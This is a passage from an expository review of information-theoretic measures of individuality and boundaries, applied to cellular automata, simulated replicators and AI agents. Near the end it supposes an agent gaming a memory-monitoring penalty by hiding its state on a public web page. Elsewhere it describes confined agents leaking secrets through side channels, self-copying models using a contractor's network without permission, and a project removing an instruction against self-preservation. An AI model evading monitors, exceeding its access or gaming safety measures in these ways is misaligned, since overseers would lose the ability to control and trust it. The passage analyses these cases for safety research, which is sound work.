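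Organisms raise the same difficulty. A body that heals a cut without a scar no longer contains information about where the cut was. Krakauer and colleagues regard such self-correction as a sign of life, but under the integrity condition it counts as a loss. The condition also covers three quarters of all possible replacements, and almost any random rearrangement of an organism's contents would kill it.

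### Membranes and other open problems

Doubrovinski also proposes a test for boundaries. A region is autonomous if changes inside it reach some later region in full, while changes to a surrounding collar of cells contribute at most k bits to that later region. Under the parity rule, all windows of the same shape give the same result, so the test doesn't single out any region. For a 4 × 4 window with a collar one cell wide, the collar contributes nothing to the eastern front at steps 8, 16, 24 and 32. At other steps it contributes up to 12 of the 16 bits that the front can hold.

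The test needs a rule that produces membranes, and two simple designs fail. If the membrane is made of ordinary cell states, a random change to a region that includes it will almost certainly break it. If the rule makes the membrane permanent, one can find the enclosed regions by checking which cells influence which others, so measuring information adds nothing. Doubrovinski therefore wants a membrane that repairs itself after a disturbance. It is still an open problem to construct a rule in which the test provably selects exactly the regions inside such membranes. It is also an open problem to construct an automaton whose family tree provably contains loops.

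The method is also hard to apply to data because no program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. A compression program gives an upper limit, but it can miss a shorter description. For example, an ordinary compressor detects no pattern in the digits of pi, although a short program can generate them. An analyst can therefore confirm continuity by finding a short enough program, but cannot in general prove that no such program exists.

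Kolmogorov complexity is less of an obstacle when testing how changes spread. Doubrovinski proves that one can instead count how many replacements lead to the same later contents, which gives nearly the same answer as Ay and Polani's information flow with the surroundings held fixed. But even a 10 × 10 square has about 10³⁰ possible replacements, so the count is practical only for small regions or for rules whose structure simplifies the counting, such as the parity rule.

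### Copying by the rule or by the object

Every pattern divides under the parity rule, so division does not show that an object reproduces itself. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026), a companion paper, attributes such copying to the dynamics instead of the object. Damaging the object is one way to test its role. *The Self-Replication Phase Diagram* (2026) reports this test in HighLife, a variant of the Game of Life, where one isolated seed pattern became eight. Deleting a single cell stopped the seed from replicating. Under the parity rule, a square with a deleted cell would still be copied four times, with the damage included.

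In *Which Structures Carry Information?*, van der Wijngaart asks which structures in a causal record carry hereditary information, without first labelling any of them as genes or organisms. A family of structures qualifies if its members multiply, one variant can give rise to another, different variants cause different products, and the copies produce further copies.

The test used a simulated world of 36 cells, where short computer programs copy themselves, mutate and overwrite one another. The search had no access to the simulator's list of organisms and mutations. For one run, Van der Wijngaart built a graph of 847,911 nodes, each representing a value that persisted in one place for a time. He found the causal links by replaying single steps with one input changed and the random events kept the same. Identical copies appear in this graph as separate nodes with their own ancestry.

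The organisms reconstructed from the graph matched all 706 in the simulator's list for that run. Van der Wijngaart then replaced the programs of newborn organisms with programs from other organisms and measured the time to their first division. In 4,135 of 4,314 swaps across four runs (95.9%), the organism divided after the time characteristic of the inserted program. In the other 179, it did not divide before the replay ended.

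With the method fixed in advance, he repeated the analysis on 40 new random seeds. It found a hereditary family in all 39 runs that had births, and 96.2% of 30,422 swaps followed the inserted program. The preregistered test still failed because in two runs the reference definition gave no division time for one heritable program.

These results are good evidence that the procedure is repeatable, but not that it detects only heredity. At the level of single instructions, a control run without mutations still produced a family of three instruction types, because the original program already contained different, causally linked instructions. The instruction that does the copying was missing from all four families in the first runs, and it appeared in only 17 of the 39 later ones.

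Van der Wijngaart also specified what would count as a birth, an organism and a time to first division, so the match with all 706 organisms partly reflects those rules. The method requires a complete record of causes and the ability to replay each step, which biologists do not have for living cells. Each simulated organism also occupies its own grid cell, so the test did not require finding where an organism ends.

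## Drawing boundaries around AI systems

The engineers who run an AI agent can usually list the components involved: a model's weights (the numbers fixed during training), the text the model is reading, its stored notes and the tools it can use. This list does not determine which of the components make up the agent.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, use an invented case to show why these boundaries matter. A household assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up an internet connection, and other companies' models join in. Three months later, it turns out that the group has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the models no longer exist, and nobody claims the model that approved the connection. A court would need to tie the act to a responsible human, which Arbel and his co-authors call thin identification. They argue that it will also need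 thick identification, which sorts AIs into lasting units with coherent goals, because penalising the wrong unit deters nothing.

A computable boundary could also show when an agent has grown. If the agent starts to rely on notes in a new place, its old boundary leaves those notes out and nC should rise. Engineers could use a boundary to specify the limits an AI must stay within, for example when they confine it to a sealed computer with a few approved outputs.

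### Directed Markov blankets

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch proposes a definition for such purposes in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*. It builds on the Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside. Once one knows the state of the blanket, the inside and the outside reveal nothing more about each other. Critch makes the blanket directed by splitting it into a part that mainly the inside controls and a part that mainly the outside controls. The world then has four components:

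- the interior V, such as an agent's weights and notes;
- the outputs O, such as a queue of outgoing messages;
- the inputs P, such as a queue of incoming messages;
- the environment E, which is everything else.

Two quantities measure how far information bypasses the proper channels:

- infiltration = I(V′,O′;E|V,O,P)
- exfiltration = I(P′,E′;V|O,P,E)

Critch combines each over time, for example by taking the average or the maximum. If both are zero, the boundary is perfect.

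If V, O and P together form the system, nC measures everything the environment adds to a prediction of their next states. Infiltration is the same measure, except that it leaves out the prediction of the next inputs. This solves the problem with sense organs. Adding the eye to the brain raised nC from 1 bit to 2, but if the eye counts as an input, infiltration is 0 because light affects the brain only through the eye.

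Exfiltration would detect a leak. Suppose a confined agent holds a new random secret bit each second, and its approved outputs reveal nothing about the bit. If an outsider can read the bit from the computer's power use with 90% accuracy, exfiltration is 0.53 bits per second.

Critch also requires the system to make decisions that keep its boundary in place. Some rule must continue to predict the system's next interior and outputs from its present interior, outputs and inputs. This partly meets Ramstead's demand for an account of how individuals maintain their boundaries. However, a steady lamp meets the requirement with the rule that nothing changes. Two steady lamps in different cities also meet it as a pair, even though no information flows between them. Like closure, the definition can therefore accept a boundary that includes too much.

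It is possible to cross a boundary without violating it. Critch gives the example of two single-celled organisms that open up to exchange DNA. If each opens according to its own decision rule, neither has violated the other's boundary. The same distinction would separate an AI assistant that reads a diary its owner has shared from one that gets around the diary's lock. Critch suspects that such norms emerge in many kinds of living systems, but calls this speculation.

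### Why a record of flows is not enough

Like the individuality scores, these measures depend on the set of histories, and many poor boundaries look sound when those histories contain little outside interference. If an agent's notes have no password but nobody outside edits them during the month of recording, infiltration is zero, even though anyone could rewrite the agent's memory. If the same software were recorded during a month of attacks, infiltration would be high.

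An analyst could add histories in which outsiders try to interfere, but would have to decide which attempts are realistic and how common they are. A causal model helps the analyst judge which attempts are realistic, because it specifies what can affect what, including effects that have not yet occurred.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define agents causally, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it is not an agent because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

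Their main example is a mouse between two squares, one of which contains cheese. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chooses three times in four and otherwise slides to the other one. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If an experimenter instead puts the cheese on the left nine times in ten and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this, the mouse should switch to going left.

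The method distinguishes a lasting change to the rules, which the mouse can learn about, from a single surprise, which it cannot. It then works as follows:

1. Hold everything fixed except two variables or rules, change one of them, and see whether the other responds. Repeat this for every pair.
2. Where a way of choosing responds to a change in some outcome, cut off the outcome's further effects. The mouse still responds to where the cheese is, so it values the cheese for its own sake. If its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, it stops responding to the ice, so position matters to it only as a means.
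3. Cut off the effects of the choice itself. A genuine decision stops responding, because nothing depends on it any more.
4. Treat decisions and valued outcomes that remain linked as one agent.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this method recovers the correct agents under five assumptions. One is that agents always choose optimally, which language models do not. Under weaker assumptions, the method still finds decisions but may also report false ones. The evidence for it is proofs and worked cases, not measurements on deployed systems.

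The definition unexpectedly excludes many trained systems. A program that learned a game by trial and error and then stopped learning is generally not an agent, because it will not adapt if the controls change. The training process is an agent, because it would have produced a different program if the controls had been different.

Whether a language model adapts depends on the period considered. If a user explains that the "delete" button now saves files, the model will probably use the button differently for the rest of the session, although its weights stay the same. The model and its text together adapt over that session, but the model does not adapt when treated as a fixed rule that assigns an action to every possible text.

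The method identifies which process makes decisions, but not where that process's memory is or where its hardware ends. The individuality scores address those questions more directly.

### An agent with an 8-bit memory

Suppose an agent uses a language model with fixed weights. The model reads and writes in a context, a limited stretch of text that the software erases after each session. The agent also has an 8-bit memory file. In each session, one bit from the context replaces the oldest bit in the file. If every context is fresh and random, the scores from one session to the next are as follows, in bits.

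| System | Environment | A\* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | File | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| File | Context | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Context and file | None measured | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Seven of the file's eight bits survive each session, and the eighth comes from the context. Grouping the context with the file raises A\* and lowers nC, so the context is part of the agent by the combined test that Krakauer and colleagues suggest. On Critch's definition, the context could be the agent's input and the file its interior, with zero infiltration.

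The table omits the weights because they never vary within a run, so they have no entropy and score zero, like the boulder. If half the runs used one model and half used another, the weights would add 1 bit, whether the models had a thousand weights or a trillion. The score reflects how many alternative models the analyst included. It doesn't measure how much depends on the weights, even though replacing them could change almost everything the agent does.

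A\* also depends on the interval over which it is measured. Over eight sessions, the file's A\* falls to 0 because none of its original bits remain, but an agent with the same weights might still behave much as before.

In practice, much of an agent's memory also enters its context. *Memorix* (2026), which covers memory for coding agents, describes rule files that the software inserts in full before the agent starts, and ordinary files that enter only when the agent opens them. Suppose the software copies the 8-bit file into every context. The context now has an A\* of 8 bits, even though the software erases it each time, because the copy and the new bit together determine the next file. To measure the context's contribution, an experimenter can overwrite it with random bits while leaving the file alone. Only the new bit passes from the context to the next session, so Â is 1 bit. If the agent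 instead rewrote the whole file from its context, Â would be 8 bits.

*Memorix* also counts outside documentation among the things an agent relies on, since the version of a manual that an agent reads often determines the commands it later writes. A manual lasts as well as a private note, so including it can raise A\* if its contents vary between histories. But thousands of other agents may use the same manual, and few people would count it as part of each agent.

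### Copies that behave alike

Two copies of a model with the same prompt will often give similar answers, so one copy's answers help predict the other's even though neither copy affects the other. Suppose half of all companies use a version that always answers "yes" and half use one that always answers "no", and each company runs two copies of its version. A copy's current answer gives 1 bit of information about its next answer, and the other copy's current answer gives the same bit. With the other copy as its environment, each copy has an A\* of 1, an A of 0 and an nC of 0, the same scores as the street lamp with the sky as its environment.

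*Individuality from information and intervention* separates identical copies by changing one and checking whether the change reaches the other. With AI agents, the outcome depends on what the copies share:

| What the copies share | Can a change to one copy's context reach the other? |
|---|---|
| Fixed weights and the same prompt | No |
| A file that both read but neither edits | No |
| A file that both read and edit | Yes |
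| Weights that developers retrain on both copies' conversations | Yes, after retraining |

Having the same fixed weights makes copies of a model alike but does not connect them. A shared notebook does connect them, even if they behave differently. The method of Kenton and colleagues could draw the boundary differently. It groups the copies as a single agent if both adapt their decisions to raise one shared score, whether or not they exchange messages.

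*The Artificial Self*, a project on how AI systems model themselves, distinguishes six coherent ways to define an AI's self, according to *This Is So Claude!* (2026): as its weights, one running instance, a collective, a lineage, a character, or a model together with its surrounding software. The project tests whether models can adopt these boundaries and whether doing so changes their behaviour. A follow-up, *incoherent ai identities can also be stable*, rewrote descriptions of AI identities to contain logical contradictions and reports that models can hold these identities stably too. A model's attachment to one description is therefore weak evidence that the description marks a real boundary.

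A successful intervention on an AI system does not always mark a boundary. Researchers can find a direction in a model's internal activity that makes it more prone to flattery, but *This Is So Claude!* points out that control over a trait does not reveal the limits of a single mind. Even one running agent may not stay the same over time. *Agent Identity Evals* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) lists randomness, sensitivity to prompts and the lack of lasting memory as threats to a stable identity.

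Arbel and colleagues propose creating units in law instead of searching for them. Their "A-corp" is a company that humans own and AIs run. It can hold money and computing power, and it acts only through a secure digital certificate. The AIs running an A-corp would have reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, and badly organised companies would run out of resources. The proposal could settle who is liable without a measure of individuality, but it is untried, and it relies on competition to produce the coherent agents that the law needs.

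### Communities of language models

Ikegami's group, which measured the *Tetrahymena* cells, has also studied language-model agents. In *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024) placed ten agents on a 50 × 50 grid. All used the same small model, Llama 2, and began without memories or personalities. At each of 100 steps, each agent exchanged messages with any others up to five squares away, rewrote a summary of its situation and chose a move.

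The agents' memories diverged, while messages within a group became similar. Some agents wrote about caves and treasure that did not exist, and these inventions spread to their neighbours. Nine of the ten agents began with the same type on a personality questionnaire, and the tenth differed slightly. After 100 steps, the agents fell into five types.

Interaction may not be the main cause of the agents' different personalities. The model samples its words partly at random, and each agent receives its own last summary as input, so small random changes could also accumulate in an isolated agent. A comparison with agents that receive no messages would help test this. Whatever their cause, different personalities would not establish individuality in the informational sense, because they do not show how well an agent's present state predicts its future.

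In *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), a later and much longer project, six agents used the internet for about twelve weeks. The underlying models keep nothing between sessions, so each time an agent wakes, the software supplies files in which the agent has described who it is and how it acts. The agent can rewrite these files, so it resembles the 8-bit example on a larger scale.

To test whether the agents became distinct, the team converted their writing into lists of numbers representing its content and measured how well each agent's output formed its own cluster. In writing that no message had prompted, the separation between agents rose from near zero in early April to a peak in mid-May, then stayed well above its starting level. The separation stayed near zero in what the agents wrote in conversation.

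This shows that the agents came to write about different things. One composed music and another made animations from text characters, which might be enough to separate them. The agents also ran on models from different companies, and the team changed the system repeatedly. In late April it removed an instruction against self-preservation and began to describe the agents as artificial life. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot cleanly distinguish the effects of such changes from spontaneous development. They did not calculate A\*, nC or NTIC, and do not claim that the agents are closed.

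### When is a group more than its members?

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applies informational measures to groups of language model agents. Ten agents each guess a number from 0 to 50, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see each other's guesses and don't know the size of the group. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all adjust in the same way, the total swings back and forth, so they do better by taking different roles.

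Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules. In the second, each agent also had an invented personality and occupation. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Success rates did not differ significantly across conditions.

One measure resembles φ. Let G be the group's error and X<sub>k</sub> the amount by which agent k's guess departs from an equal share of the target. The score is

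I(G′;G) − Σ I(G′;X<sub>k</sub>),

which is positive if the group's error predicts its own future better than the separate contributions of its members do. Another measure looks for synergy between pairs of agents, and a third asks how well three agents together predict the group's next error.

Riedl compared the scores with two kinds of shuffled record. Swapping guesses between agents within a round destroys any lasting roles, and shuffling blocks of time disrupts coordination from round to round. He also removed steady trends, which was sensible because drift made the results badly misleading in the tests that Papadopoulos and Psannis ran on learning agents.

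| Result | Rules only | With personalities | Also thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Do three agents predict the group's next error? | No (p = 0.97) | No (p = 0.85) | Yes (p < 0.001) |

When Riedl pooled the groups, the φ-like score was above its shuffled baseline in all three conditions. But only 3.5% of individual groups passed the 5% threshold, no more than expected by chance, so the pooled result must come mostly from small differences across many groups or from a few extreme ones. Some corrected scores are also hard to interpret. Riedl sorted the errors into two classes, so the uncorrected score cannot exceed 1 bit, but corrected scores reached 4.9. In the groups with such high scores, most of the score came from a strongly negative baseline.

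In the test of pairs, which groups count as integrated depends on the baseline. With guesses sorted into three classes and steady trends removed, synergy was significant in the first two conditions but not in the third (p = 0.99). When Riedl compared the agents with simulated players who always guess the midpoint of the remaining range, only the third condition showed significant synergy (p = 0.025). He regards this second test as stricter, perhaps rightly, because it excludes patterns that arise without coordination.

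The groups told to think about others were the most predictable, but a third agent added almost nothing to the best pair. Riedl concludes that these agents mainly aligned with the shared feedback. That feedback is either "too high" or "too low", so one agent's guess can convey at most 1 bit per round to the others, and it affects them only if it changes which feedback the group receives.

Neither synergy nor redundancy (the shared part) predicted success alone, but groups with both tended to do better. Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. The three more capable ones gave broadly similar results, but the smallest mostly failed to escape the swings. Because he assigned the prompts at random, he can attribute differences between the conditions to the prompts. He also estimates that telling agents to think about others improved performance indirectly, by increasing synergy, though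 this result fell just short of significance (p = 0.053). The synergy scores show only that earlier guesses predict later ones, not which agents influence which. The study is the closest thing so far to a test of whether a group of AI agents forms one system, but it covers only one game.

### How far an agent's actions reach

Instead of asking where an agent ends, one can ask how much it affects what lies outside. Empowerment measures this as the information that an agent's actions carry about later states of the world. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, calculate

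I(a;s\*|s),

where s is the present state, a is the action and s\* is the state after a random number of further steps. The original definition uses the best possible mixture of actions, whereas this version uses the actions that the agent actually takes.

States described in language are hard to count, because different phrases, such as "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2", can describe the same state. Song and his co-authors convert text into lists of numbers and train neural networks to recognise which future followed which state and action. They then subtract an estimate based only on the present state from one based on both the state and the action.

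They tested the estimates in two games small enough to calculate empowerment exactly. Agents either moved around a 5 × 5 grid with boxes or solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with 81 arrangements of four disks on three rods. The estimates' rank correlations with the true values ranged from 0.80 to 0.94, and the estimates stayed accurate when the same states were described in different words. Agents shut in by fixed boxes had little empowerment, while those that could push the boxes aside had the most. In web-browsing and tool-use tasks, where empowerment couldn't be calculated exactly, the estimates correlated strongly with performance.

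The score can still be low for a powerful agent. If an agent always takes the same action in a given state, knowing the state removes all uncertainty about the action, so empowerment is zero however large the action's effects. Song and colleagues varied the agents' goals in their games, which made the actions vary, but an agent with one fixed goal and a reliable plan might score close to zero.

Empowerment also takes the division between agent and world as given. It includes what an agent achieves through approved actions, so it complements exfiltration, which covers only what bypasses them. For example, an agent that sends persuasive messages could have high empowerment and no exfiltration.

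### What software makes easier, and what it does not

With AI systems, researchers can get much of the data and experimental control that biologists lack. Engineers can record a model's internal state, or save an agent and rerun it from the same moment with the same random choices, changing a single word. They can also put the same agent in thousands of situations. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) uses this control to study how behaviour spreads through a network. It measures how a single agent responds to its neighbours, which studies of human crowds have usually had to assume. It then predicts the whole network's behaviour from that response and compares the prediction with full simulations.

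These advantages depend on access, because someone who can reach a commercial model only through its public interface cannot inspect its weights or hold its random choices fixed. Even with full access, there are far too many variables for a search over boundaries, so the analyst has to group them first. The natural groups are the engineers' components, such as files and servers, but these may not match the units in which the agent operates. For example, Arbel and colleagues note that a single conversation can move between chips in different parts of the world.

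Agents also change faster than organisms. During the twelve weeks of *OpenLife*, the team and the agents added tools, sensors and background processes, and the agents gained control over how often they woke. A boundary estimated in April might have missed much of the system in June, and pooling data from the two periods would have mixed development with drift.

The hardest problem arises if developers use a score as a target or a safety limit. Suppose they penalise an agent for carrying information between sessions, but monitor only its memory file. An agent that moves its eight bits to a public web page reduces the file's A\* from 7 to 0 without forgetting anything. Training could favour this solution even if nobody intended it, whereas bacteria are under no pressure to appear smaller when measured. None of the experiments above trained agents against the measure it reported, so their results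 do not indicate how reliable any of these scores would remain under such training.

| Use of a boundary | Nearest work so far | A test that software makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding which process is the agent | Proofs and worked cases by Kenton and colleagues | Change what a deployed agent's actions do, and see which component adapts |
| Deciding whether a group is one system | 600 recorded groups in the main experiment by Riedl | Replay a round with one guess changed, and follow the effects |
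| Noticing growth | Twelve weeks of changing agents observed by Masumori and colleagues | Give an agent a second memory, and check whether nC reveals it to analysts who don't know |
| Stating what an agent must not cross | The definition in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, without measurements | Build a leak of known size into a sealed computer, and estimate exfiltration |
| Resisting manipulation | The argument from the hidden web page | Train an agent to lower its score, and look for memory outside the measured variables |
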